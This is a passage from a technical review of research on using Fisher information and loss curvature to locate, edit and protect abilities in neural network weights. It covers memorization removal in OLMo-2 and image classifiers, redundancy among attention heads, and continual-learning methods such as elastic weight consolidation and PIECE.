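Agreement between layer rankings would still be unsurprising. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the highest layer's value is about 1,700 times the lowest, so the order would change little even if some layers scored twice as high on mathematics. Averaging over a layer also hides specialized weights, just as summing scores over a neuron does.

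So the scores could mostly measure general sensitivity at the layer level and still pick out specialized weights within each layer. A better test would rank individual weights on random tokens and on mathematics, then compare the lists. A large overlap would mean that ranking by the mathematics score alone mostly finds weights that matter for any input. Random tokens would also make a useful second reference set.

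Xia's merging results don't settle the question, because the method makes little use of the differences between layers. Its formula keeps the merging strength of the main layers between 0.5 and about 0.73, even though the Fisher values span a 1,700-fold range. The table shows accuracy at the 7-billion-parameter scale for three methods that differ only in how they set each layer's merging strength.

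| How the method sets merging strength | Average of five mathematics tests | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every layer | 60.2 | 20.0 |
| Fisher values from random tokens | 59.7 | 26.7 |
| Activations on calibration data | 60.0 | 33.3 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each gap in the last column is a difference of two problems. On the other five tests, the three methods are practically equal. A more elaborate version does better, but it also trims small changes and rescales some layers, so its gains can't be attributed to the ranking.

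These studies provide little evidence about whether Fisher scores find task-specific weights in language models. Bair and colleagues used only ablation, Cui and colleagues used first-order scores, Elhelo and colleagues trained masks, and Xia used Fisher scores without ablating anything. Tests such as those of selective synaptic dampening on image classifiers remain more direct evidence about Fisher scores for individual weights.

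### Whether locating knowledge helps to change it

Another way to check a location is to edit the model there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and finds the layers where restoring the original activations brings back the right answer, and then edited facts at different layers. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting where an edit would work, whereas the choice of layer predicted success very well.

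This means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact, because an edit can succeed by overriding the fact somewhere else. The 2025 unlearning research cited in *LACUNA* supports the same conclusion. Causal tracing may still have found the right layers.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested localization more directly in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* In one benchmark, they trained a small, known set of weights to store new text, then checked whether five methods, none of which used curvature, could find those weights. In the other, they ablated the neurons that each method had chosen for a passage memorized during ordinary training and measured how much of the passage the model forgot. All five methods had some success locating the text, and those adapted from pruning did well on both benchmarks. But even the successful methods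 chose neurons that also mattered for other memorized passages.

*LACUNA* has since extended the idea of planting knowledge in known weights, and Elhelo and colleagues make their masks more specific by training for specificity explicitly. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation for why the weights identified by localization may not be the best ones to edit. A component can look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights don't implement the ability. To find the source, they copy the weights of one component at a time from an instruction-trained model into its base model, and measure how much of the trained model's internal response to instructions this restores. Their results suggest that early components supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather it, and later components turn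 it into a response. Ablating any of these could stop the model from following instructions, so ablation alone can't distinguish the source of the signal from the components that relay it.

### Redundancy

A weight can also contribute to a task but get a low sensitivity score because other weights can replace it. Suppose two attention heads each add 4 to the score of the right answer, and the only other answer has a score of 3. Either head alone is enough for the model to choose the right answer.

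| Heads removed | Probability of the right answer | Rise in loss | Rise predicted from Fisher curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 73.1% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both | 4.7% | 3.04 | 0.21 |

Removing either head alone doesn't change accuracy, so both heads score zero, although the model needs at least one of them. The loss does increase when one head is removed, but removing both increases it by five times the sum of the separate increases. The curvature estimate is too low in both cases because the intact model is so confident that small changes hardly affect its prediction.

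The random trials that Bair and colleagues used would probably miss such a pair. Each of the 100 trials turned off 2% of the heads, so two particular heads would be off together only 0.04 times on average. Their comparison with slower methods gives some evidence that heads interact in this way. One method ablated every head once and took the five with the largest effects. Another repeated the search after removing each chosen head, so it could find heads that matter only once others are gone. Repeating the search raised the damage from 47.9 to 55.4 points on GSM8K, from 43.4 to 59.3 on rhyming and from 59.9 to 87.5 on swearing.

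Redundancy can also make weights look more specific than they are. If a head is used for both mathematics and programming, but other components can replace it only for programming, ablating the head will harm only mathematics. The ablation shows which tasks the model can't do without the head, but not every task the head is used for.

Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many sets of components support each fact. They suggest finding one set, excluding it and searching again for the same fact and format. Their experiments with reasoning already suggest some redundancy, since the model could still retrieve at least some of the facts that seemed lost. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating a format's own mask for landmark facts lowered the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, but only by 12% to 30% when the model reasoned in writing first.

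## Ordering weight directions by curvature to separate memorized text from shared abilities

Most of the methods covered so far need examples of the capability under study. Memorized text is hard to study this way because nobody has a complete list of what a language model has memorized. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, rank the directions in a layer's weights by average curvature, which they compute from a sample of ordinary training text. They then delete the directions with the lowest curvature. In their tests, the edited models lost most of their memorized passages but kept most of their ability to reason.

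### Single examples and averages

Earlier research linked memorization to high curvature, which makes deleting low-curvature weight directions look like a mistake. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy measured how sharply the loss curves around each training example, averaged over training. On popular image datasets, examples with high curvature tended to be those other methods had identified as memorized. They measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights, but the reasoning is similar. In both cases, a small change can break a model's exact fit to one example.

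Averaging curvature over a dataset can reverse the order of directions found on a single example. Suppose a sample has 10,000 examples, and one direction in weight space has curvature 1 on all of them because they all rely on the same mechanism. A memorized example has its own direction, with curvature 100 on that example and 0 on the others. This direction is 100 times as curved as the shared one on the memorized example, but its average curvature over the sample is 0.01, a hundredth of the shared direction's.

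Merullo and colleagues write that the directions of individual examples largely cancel when averaged, but "fade" would be more accurate because contributions to the Fisher information are never negative.

Confidence probably lowers the curvature of memorized text as well, because Fisher values shrink as predictions become more certain. Fisher curvature may therefore be low even on a passage the model recites with near certainty. Garg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by averaging over training, which includes the period before the model became confident.

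Merullo and colleagues estimate curvature with K-FAC, which tends to underestimate the curvature of specialized weights. This should push rare directions even lower in the ordering. The error is a drawback for most uses, but here it might help separate memorized text from everything else.

None of these arguments is specific to memorization. A direction also has low average curvature if it supports a skill that few examples in the sample require. Conversely, a direction that supports recall of a passage repeated thousands of times in the training data could have fairly high average curvature.

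### The edit

The procedure starts from K-FAC's two factors for a layer, $A$ for its inputs and $S$ for the gradients at its outputs. Merullo and colleagues estimated both from about 20 million tokens of training text, with labels sampled from the model's predictions. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\alpha_j$, and $u_i$ those of $S$, with eigenvalues $\sigma_i$. The weight matrix can be written exactly as a sum of components:

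$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The coefficient $C_{ij}$ is the size of the component along direction $u_iv_j^{\top}$, and $\sigma_i\alpha_j$ is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature there. The edit sorts the components by $\sigma_i\alpha_j$ and keeps them from the top down until the kept set $K$ holds a chosen share $\rho$ of the total:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in K}\sigma_i\alpha_j\;\ge\;\rho\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j\Big)$$

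It then sets every other $C_{ij}$ to zero and converts the result back to ordinary weights. In the earlier two-by-two K-FAC example, the four curvatures were 9, 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 16. With $\rho=0.6$, the kept curvatures must sum to at least 9.6, so the edit keeps the direction with curvature 9 and one of those with curvature 3.

An edit that keeps 60% of a layer's total curvature can keep far fewer than 60% of its directions. For example, if a layer had 4,096 by 11,008 weights and the curvature of its nth direction were proportional to 1/n, the top 31,000 directions, fewer than one in a thousand, would hold 60% of the total. Real layers won't follow this rule exactly, but an edit at this threshold can change the weights too much for the second-order expansion to predict the result reliably.

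The ranking also ignores the size of each component. Suppose one component has curvature 9 and size 0.1, while another has curvature 1 and size 4. The predicted increases in loss from deleting them are

$$\tfrac12\times9\times0.1^2=0.045\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\times1\times4^2=8$$

but the edit deletes the second one first. A deletion-cost score such as the one in *LSVD* (2026), a compression method based on K-FAC, would choose the first.

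Ignoring size may still be reasonable when the aim is to remove memorized text. Training often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights unless the loss gradient counteracts it. A large component in a direction with low average curvature could therefore be one that strongly reduced the loss on a few examples during training, as one would expect of a memorized passage. This explanation is speculative but testable. An unreviewed replication project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, includes code for a modified score, $\sigma_i\alpha_jC_{ij}^2$, which is twice the predicted increase in loss from deleting the component. The project has no results of its own yet and lists only the original paper's figures as targets. Its developer, omrifahn, also had to guess which layers to edit in the smaller of the two language models, because the paper doesn't specify them.

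### Recitation in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They first checked whether memorized passages and ordinary text activate different directions. At the input to the feed-forward block in layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to ordinary text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. These differences match the prediction, but both kinds of text activate directions at both ends of the ordering.

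They then edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. One test set consisted of passages from Dolma, the training corpus, for which the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. The other contained 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete. The researchers did not use the quotations for training or choosing settings.

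For comparison, they ran BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains a binary mask over individual feed-forward weights to raise the loss on known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. They also tried plain singular-value truncation, which splits a weight matrix into components, ranks them by size alone without using any data, and deletes the smallest.

| Model and method | Dolma passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations completed exactly (%) | Perplexity on other text |
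|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, trained mask | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, trained mask | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |
| 1B, curvature | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |

The trained mask mostly affects passages like those it was trained on, while the curvature edit generalizes much better to the quotations. This is the strongest result in the comparison because the methods raise perplexity by similar amounts in the larger model. General damage therefore can't fully explain the loss of the quotations, since the mask would then have removed more of them.

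Given a memorized prompt, the masked model often repeats a meaningless word, while the curvature-edited model usually writes something coherent that differs from the memorized text. After the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the curvature-edited model still produced "Privet Drive" but placed the street in London. It continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly for at least the first few phrases. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that text repeated very often has higher average curvature than text that appears a few times.

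The curvature edit raises perplexity on other text by 20%, an increase of 0.18 in the average loss per token. The mask changes the model's ordinary predictions less. A comparison of the ten most likely next tokens before and after editing gives the mask a score of 0.97 out of 1 and the curvature edit 0.91. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the mask also has lower perplexity than the curvature edit.

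Exact recitation is a fragile measure, since a model that got each token right 93% of the time would recite only about 3% of 48-token passages without an error. Merullo and colleagues therefore also counted near matches, allowing a quarter of the tokens to differ. By this measure, the edited 7B model still recited 8.8% of the Dolma passages and 23.8% of the quotations, so most of its outputs differed from the original in more than a quarter of their tokens. Some of the text is still recoverable, however. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average stretch of exactly matching text grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

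### How much the curvature ordering contributes

In the 7B model, singular-value truncation did about as well as the curvature edit. The two differed by 1.4 percentage points on the quotations, well within sampling noise for 512 items. Sorting components by size, without gradients or text, was therefore enough to suppress recitation in this model.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two orderings may partly coincide. If the largest singular directions of a weight matrix line up with the most common patterns in its inputs, then truncating the small ones also removes directions of low curvature. They did not test this alignment directly. Another explanation is that verbatim recitation depends on many small contributions, so any heavy truncation in the right layers disrupts it. Deleting random directions from the same layers until the model reaches the same perplexity would help distinguish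 these explanations, but their language-model comparison doesn't include that test.

The evidence for using curvature is stronger in the smaller model, where the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact and the singular-value edit left 39.6%. The curvature edit also had slightly lower perplexity. The difference in intact quotations is too large to be sampling noise, although each method's results also depend on how well the researchers chose its settings.

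Merullo and colleagues used 500 known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep. Goodfire's own explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, acknowledges that both choices relied on a small set of known memorized data. The ranking itself needs no memorized examples, so the advantage they claim over the trained mask, that no forget set is required, applies only to that step. They searched single layers and combinations of up to three, with thresholds from 60% to 90%. The chosen threshold was the lowest one tested, so the best value may be lower.

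An unsupervised ranking is still useful if a few hundred labelled passages are enough to tune it, because the results on the quotations show that the effect extends beyond those passages. But nobody has shown that the edit works on a model whose memorized text is completely unknown.

### Which abilities survive

Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7B model on various tasks and divided each score by the original model's score. The table gives the range of these ratios for each type of task, with one example of each type.

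| Type of task | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4, 81.2 |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0, 72.0 |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7, 59.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5, 44.7 |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Dolma passages: 99.9, 3.4 |

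Comparing the two kinds of factual question is informative because the questions are similar. The edited model can still answer questions from a given text, but it has lost some of the answers it used to produce from its weights.

Comparing tasks by the share of the original score kept exaggerates the contrast in some places. Guessing on a true-or-false task scores about 50%, so a model that had completely lost the ability to evaluate Boolean expressions would still keep about 65% of its original score, while a model that can't do grade-school arithmetic would keep almost nothing. This doesn't undermine the Boolean result, since accuracy rose there, but keeping 95% to 106% of the original score on tasks with two or three options is less impressive than it looks.

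In other cases, the damage was greater than the ranges suggest. The average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, stayed at 95% of its original value, but accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. Scores on most of the tasks that involve no calculation changed by less than four points. The same division appears in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while the computer science score stayed at 26%.

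The trained mask did much less harm to arithmetic and factual recall, with 61.0% on GSM8K and 77.9% on PopQA. So the curvature edit is better at removing memorized text in general, but it also removes more knowledge.

Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edited model follows exactly the same reasoning as before, but adds 20, 80 and 160 and gets 220 instead of 260. They leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that little of its text requires. Ordering directions by curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because either mechanism would have low average curvature if few tokens used it.

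Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), by a group that includes two of the same researchers, gives some support to the second possibility. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the group found one set of neurons that adds numbers and answers questions about days and months. The neurons represent each number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add the remainders separately. Several tasks share this general method, which computes answers rather than recalling memorized ones. But this evidence comes from a different model, and the group had to amplify the representations to many times their natural size to change the model's answers, so it doesn't settle what the edit removed from OLMo-2.

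The results for individual facts also suggest that the curvature ordering measures how often the model uses a direction. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city barely changed after the edit, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues sorted the relations roughly by how often they occur in training text, using a ranking from an earlier OLMo model, and found the largest losses among the rarest.

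If this reading is right, the effect of the edit should depend on the text used to compute the curvature. Adding more arithmetic to the 20 million tokens would raise the average curvature of the directions that arithmetic uses, so the same edit should preserve more arithmetic ability. This straightforward experiment would show whether the method can protect a chosen skill.

### Image classifiers with wrong labels

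In language models, it's often unclear what counts as memorization. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can assign wrong labels at random, and a model can fit those labels only by memorizing them.

Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after changing the labels of 10% of the training images. They then edited the feed-forward matrices in the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

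| Vision transformer | Wrong labels reproduced (%) | True labels given to those images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Singular values | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
| Curvature | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

The two edits remove the memorized wrong labels equally well, but the curvature edit does less damage to everything else. After the curvature edit, the model classifies two thirds of the mislabelled images correctly, although training had penalized it for doing so. A network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% accuracy on new images, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to label noise. Together with the results from the smaller language model, this is the main evidence that ordering by curvature works better than ordering by size.

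Weight decay strongly affected the separation. The researchers trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of weight decay. The gap between high-curvature and low-curvature directions usually grew with weight decay, with a jump at around 0.3, the standard setting for this kind of network. The ordering may therefore work poorly on models trained with little weight decay.

### Exact Fisher matrices on small networks

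K-FAC's directions and curvature values can both be wrong, so it's hard to know whether these results reflect the Fisher information or the approximation. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) removes that uncertainty by computing the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, with all ten labels weighted by the model's probabilities. This is possible only for small networks, so the paper uses ResNet-20, a convolutional classifier. In the standard design, its largest layer has 36,864 weights, which gives a Fisher matrix with 1.4 billion entries.

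For each layer, they found the eigenvectors of the matrix, kept the part of the weights along the top $k$, and deleted the rest. Increasing $k$ from zero shows which abilities return first.

In one experiment, researchers added 500 images of random noise, each with a random label, to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network learned all 500. When the researchers restored directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs came close to its maximum at about 45 directions, roughly a tenth of the number of weights in that layer in the standard design. Accuracy on the noise images was still below 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on training and test photographs recovered together, so the edit wasn't simply removing everything the network had learned about its training set.

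The last layer showed no separation. Accuracy on the photographs and the noise images rose together from the first few directions, and about 5% of the directions carried nearly all of the layer's useful information. Bernstein and colleagues think that by the last layer the network represents both kinds of image in the same way. An exact curvature estimate therefore doesn't guarantee a useful ordering, which supports Merullo and colleagues' decision to search for the right layers.

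In another experiment, all the images were real photographs, but 10% had wrong labels. The researchers computed the Fisher matrix twice, once on correctly labelled images only and once on a sample of the whole training set. In the first layer, the two matrices gave similar results. The top directions favored the correctly labelled images, and the network gave many of the mislabelled images their true labels, though it still reproduced some of the wrong labels. In a late convolutional layer, the matrix from correctly labelled images separated the two groups clearly, and the matrix from the full sample separated them much less clearly. When the researchers edited all the layers together, only the matrix from correctly labelled images separated the groups.

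The difference comes from including the images on which the network had memorized a wrong answer. These made up a tenth of the training set, which is enough to raise the average curvature of the directions that encode those answers. The wrong labels themselves can't cause the difference, because the Fisher calculation draws its labels from the model's predictions.

This is a serious limitation in practice. Someone who knows which images are mislabeled can leave them out of the Fisher calculation, but could also correct the labels and retrain. The problem may be milder for language models. A sample of 20 million tokens contains only a small part of the training text, so most memorized passages probably contribute nothing to the average. However, Merullo and colleagues got a strong separation in the vision transformer, even though 10% of its labels were also wrong and they took their curvature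 statistics from its training images. The two networks differ in design, size and dataset, and nobody has tested which of these explains the different results.

### How many examples contribute to each direction

The explanation for the ordering makes a prediction that exact matrices can test. High-curvature directions should get their curvature from many examples and low-curvature directions from only a few. The contribution of example $i$ to eigenvector $u_k$ is $c_i=u_k^{\top}F_iu_k$, where $F_i$ is the Fisher matrix of that example alone. Bernstein and colleagues summarize the contributions in a participation ratio:

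$$\Psi_k=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

If all $n$ examples contribute equally, the ratio is 1. If 10 out of 100 contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, it is $10^2/(100\times10)=0.1$.

In the first layer of the network trained on noise images, the ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the top of the ordering to the bottom. As the explanation predicts, photographs dominated the top directions, while the noise images contributed mainly at the bottom.

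The prediction failed with wrong labels, because correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed to the curvature in the same proportion all along the ordering. But keeping only the top directions of the same layer still favored the correct labels. A mislabelled photograph of a cat looks like any other photograph of a cat, so it probably activates the same top directions and makes the network's predictions sensitive to them in the same way. The memorized answers must therefore depend on the low-curvature directions for some reason other than mislabelled images supplying most of the curvature there.

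Bernstein and colleagues also tried the single-example approach, deleting from the network the most curved directions of one image's Fisher matrix. Noise images and mislabelled photographs were more likely than ordinary photographs to lose their learned label. Mislabelled photographs switched to their true label more often than they kept the false one. This agrees with the older finding that memorized examples are individually fragile.

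More surprisingly, deleting the top nine directions of a single noise image reduced average accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on test photographs fell by less than a point. So the noise images share some directions with one another but not with the photographs, rather than each having a private direction as in the example with 10,000 examples. Deleting the directions of a mislabelled photograph, by contrast, left accuracy on the other wrong labels at 99.8%.

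### Memorized tasks in a small transformer

A model can also memorize tasks instead of individual examples. Bernstein and colleagues trained a three-block transformer on lists of pairs, each made up of five input numbers and a weighted sum of them. The weighting stayed the same within a list but varied between lists, so the model had to infer it from the earlier pairs. All the training lists used weightings from a small, fixed set. Early in training, the model got better at weightings it had never seen. Later it memorized the fixed set and got worse at new ones.

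Keeping only the top Fisher directions of the second block's feed-forward layer brought performance on new weightings about halfway back to its best level during training, but made performance on the memorized ones worse. The general method was therefore still present in the finished network, and the memorized solutions were interfering with it.

In every other layer, the same edit worsened performance on both old and new weightings. Earlier studies had also traced this kind of memorization to feed-forward layers. But finding the right layer required a test on new tasks, much as Merullo and colleagues needed passages already known to be memorized.

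### A linear model of memorized label noise

Bernstein and colleagues also constructed a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has $r$ useful features, which determine its $r$ labels, and $d$ random features, which they call a barcode. The barcode differs from example to example and is unrelated to the labels. Before training, they flip the signs of some labels at random.

Least-squares regression on $n$ examples gives a predictor with a part for each kind of feature:

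$$\hat y=\hat\Theta_s\,s+\hat\Theta_z\,z$$

Here $s$ holds the useful features and $z$ holds the barcode. With unlimited data, the barcode coefficients $\hat\Theta_z$ would be zero. In a finite sample, some barcode features correlate with the sign changes by chance. Memorization in this model occurs when the regression uses these chance correlations to fit the wrong labels.

Now delete $\hat\Theta_z$ after training and test the predictor on new examples with correct labels. A new example's barcode is unrelated to anything in the training set, so the term $\hat\Theta_z z$ only added noise to the prediction. If each barcode feature has variance 1, the noise adds the sum of the squared barcode coefficients to the expected squared error. Averaging that sum over the random labels and barcodes gives the risk removed:

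$$\Delta R=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\xi)\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\xi)$ is the total variance of the label noise. The $r$ useful features use up $r$ of the $n$ examples' degrees of freedom, and the fraction comes from the average inverse of a random Gaussian covariance matrix. The formula holds when $n-r>d+1$.

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 330 barcode features, the fraction is 330/659, so deleting the barcode removes an error equal to about half the variance of the label noise. The result depends heavily on the size of the barcode:

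| Barcode features | Risk removed, as a multiple of label-noise variance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 330 | 0.50 |
| 660 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 10.1 |

A model with a larger barcode has more ways to fit noise, so it makes larger errors on new examples. Without label noise, a larger barcode does not have this effect, because the useful features explain the labels perfectly and the barcode is not needed to fit them.

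With 330 barcode features, the linear model can fit only about a third of the label noise in its training set, whereas ResNet-20 fitted every wrong label. The linear model explains why deleting some weights after training can improve predictions, but it doesn't fully account for a network that has learned every example.

### When useful features are lost too

To use the formula, we must know which features are the barcode. With the Fisher ordering, we have to infer this from curvature. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a feature is its mean square, so features that vary more rank higher. Barcode features all have a true variance of 1, so a useful feature with a much larger variance will rank above them.

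In a finite sample, random features don't all look alike. Some combinations of barcode features vary more than others by chance, and with the numbers above their measured variance can reach about 2.5. A useful feature stands out as a separate direction only if its variance $\mu^2$ satisfies

$$\mu^2>1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

which is 1.58 here. Below that threshold, the eigenvectors mix the useful feature with the barcode. A feature with a variance of 1.3 might predict its label perfectly and vary more than any single barcode feature, yet deleting the low-curvature directions would remove much of it.

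Whether the edit still helps depends on the amount of label noise. Suppose there are 10 labels, each with variance 1, and the edit removes the whole barcode along with some of the useful features. Ignoring small errors in the remaining coefficients, the gains and losses in squared error are:

| Share of labels with the wrong sign | Gain from removing the barcode | Loss from each useful feature removed |
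|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 4.21 | 0.64 |

With 1% wrong labels, losing a single useful feature does five times as much harm as the edit does good. With 10%, the edit still helps overall if it loses one useful feature but not two, and with 30% it can lose six and still help. Bernstein and colleagues find the same pattern when they calculate the error for each number of directions kept. The error is lowest with every direction kept if labels are mostly correct, and with only some kept if there is more noise.

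Ordinary text doesn't have random labels, so a language model may gain less from removing low-curvature directions than an image classifier trained on wrong labels. This fits the results from Merullo and colleagues, whose edit improved the vision transformer's accuracy on new images but raised the perplexity of both language models. Rare facts and arithmetic could be the language models' equivalent of weak useful features, with too little average curvature to stand out from memorized text. *CurvDelta* (2026) instead adds new information in low-curvature directions, to limit the effect on the rest of the model.

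## Changing a model while protecting its general abilities

*CurvDelta* adds information along low-curvature directions. It uses a sensitivity estimate to find where a model can change without losing what it already does, whereas such estimates are usually used to choose which weights to delete. The best-known early method for protecting a model's abilities, elastic weight consolidation, protects weights one at a time. *CrispEdit*, a 2026 method for language models, protects directions instead, and treats changes along low-curvature directions as nearly harmless. That seems to contradict Merullo and colleagues, who found that deleting such directions damaged arithmetic and the recall of rare facts.

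### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task A and then task B often abruptly loses its ability to do A, because training on B changes weights that A depends on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed slowing changes to the weights that matter most to A, by analogy with how brains seem to protect important synapses.

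Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training on A. If they are at a minimum of A's loss, the gradient term vanishes and

$$L_A(\theta)\approx L_A(\theta^*)+\frac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*)$$

Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information, keeping only its diagonal entries $F_i$ and adding the result to B's loss gives

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

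With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is the estimated rise in A's loss. A larger $\lambda$ gives the old task higher priority. The method stores only two numbers per weight and needs no data from A during the new training.

The penalty works like a spring. Suppose B's loss along one weight has curvature $b$ and its minimum at $\theta_B$. The weight then settles at

$$\frac{b\,\theta_B+\lambda F\theta^*}{b+\lambda F}$$

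If $b=1$ and $\lambda F=9$, the weight moves only a tenth of the way towards B's preferred value.

The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can prevent a change that would help the old task. Suppose that, in the earlier network with diagonal entries of 5 and off-diagonal entries of 4, the new task requires the first weight to rise by one unit and doesn't depend on the second.

| Change in the two weights | Penalty | Rise in the old loss |
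|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, −0.8) | 4.1 | 0.9 |

Lowering the second weight would undo most of the damage, but the penalty holds it in place. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it scales both penalties equally.

The method still reduces forgetting in practice, as van de Ven's tests showed. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found less forgetting on sequences of shuffled and rotated handwritten digits, though the method made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the approach promising but considers parts of its theoretical basis unresolved.

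### Training a tenth of a percent of the weights

Developers rarely have a language model's pretraining data, so few can compute Fisher values for everything it learned in pretraining. PIECE, the method introduced in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025), uses only the new task's data. It scores every weight by its importance to the new task, trains the 0.1% with the highest scores and freezes the rest. This protects old abilities by changing very few weights, but it doesn't measure which weights those abilities depend on.

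One version ranks weights by the empirical Fisher. The other uses

$$S_i=\frac{|\bar g_i|}{\sqrt{\overline{g_i^2}+\xi}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the new task's examples and $\xi$ is a small constant. The reasoning starts from the best step for a single weight, which is its gradient divided by its curvature. Dividing that step by the uncertainty in the weight's best value, one over the square root of the curvature, leaves the gradient over the square root of the curvature. PIECE then substitutes the empirical Fisher for the curvature.

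The two scores can rank weights in opposite orders. A weight with gradients of +10 and −10 on two examples has a Fisher score of 100 but a normalized score of 0, because the gradients cancel. A weight with a gradient of 1 on both examples has a Fisher score of 1 and a normalized score close to 1. A weight with a gradient of 0.001 on every example also has a normalized score close to 1, unless $\xi$ is large enough to prevent it.

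The researchers trained three language models on eight tasks in sequence, with 1,000 examples per task, and used the HumanEval programming test to measure what the models retained. The table shows results for two of the models, averaged over three task orders. "New tasks" is the average score on the eight tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Llama3-8B, new tasks | Llama3-8B, HumanEval | Qwen3-14B, new tasks | Qwen3-14B, HumanEval |
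|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 29.7 | 0.2 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 34.7 | 0.8 | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Mix in examples from earlier tasks | 42.6 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 61.0 |
| Train only normalization weights | 30.9 | 31.3 | 22.2 | 48.2 |
| PIECE, Fisher score | 41.5 | 30.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| PIECE, normalized score | 46.5 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 58.9 |

In Llama3-8B, PIECE preserved programming ability that the first three methods destroyed. The test put elastic weight consolidation at a disadvantage, because it had no pretraining data from which to compute Fisher values. In Qwen3-14B, which trained for one pass over each task instead of five, ordinary training kept as much programming ability as PIECE did. The HumanEval results don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that PIECE has a clear advantage in this model too.

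Training only the normalization weights also preserved Llama3-8B's programming ability, though the model learned much less. The protection may therefore come mostly from changing few weights, while the scores help mainly with learning the new tasks. Training a random 0.1% of the weights would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include that.

### Protected weights that change during training

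By contrast, *Evolving Parameter Isolation* scores weights by their squared gradients, freezes those with the highest scores, and trains the rest. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) designed it, in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, because the important weights change during fine-tuning. The method keeps a running average of squared gradients and rescales the scores within each layer to between 0 and 1. Every 500 steps, it freezes the top 1% of weights across the whole model and unfreezes any that are no longer in that group. The scores are empirical Fisher values computed from batch gradients, so they have the faults described earlier.

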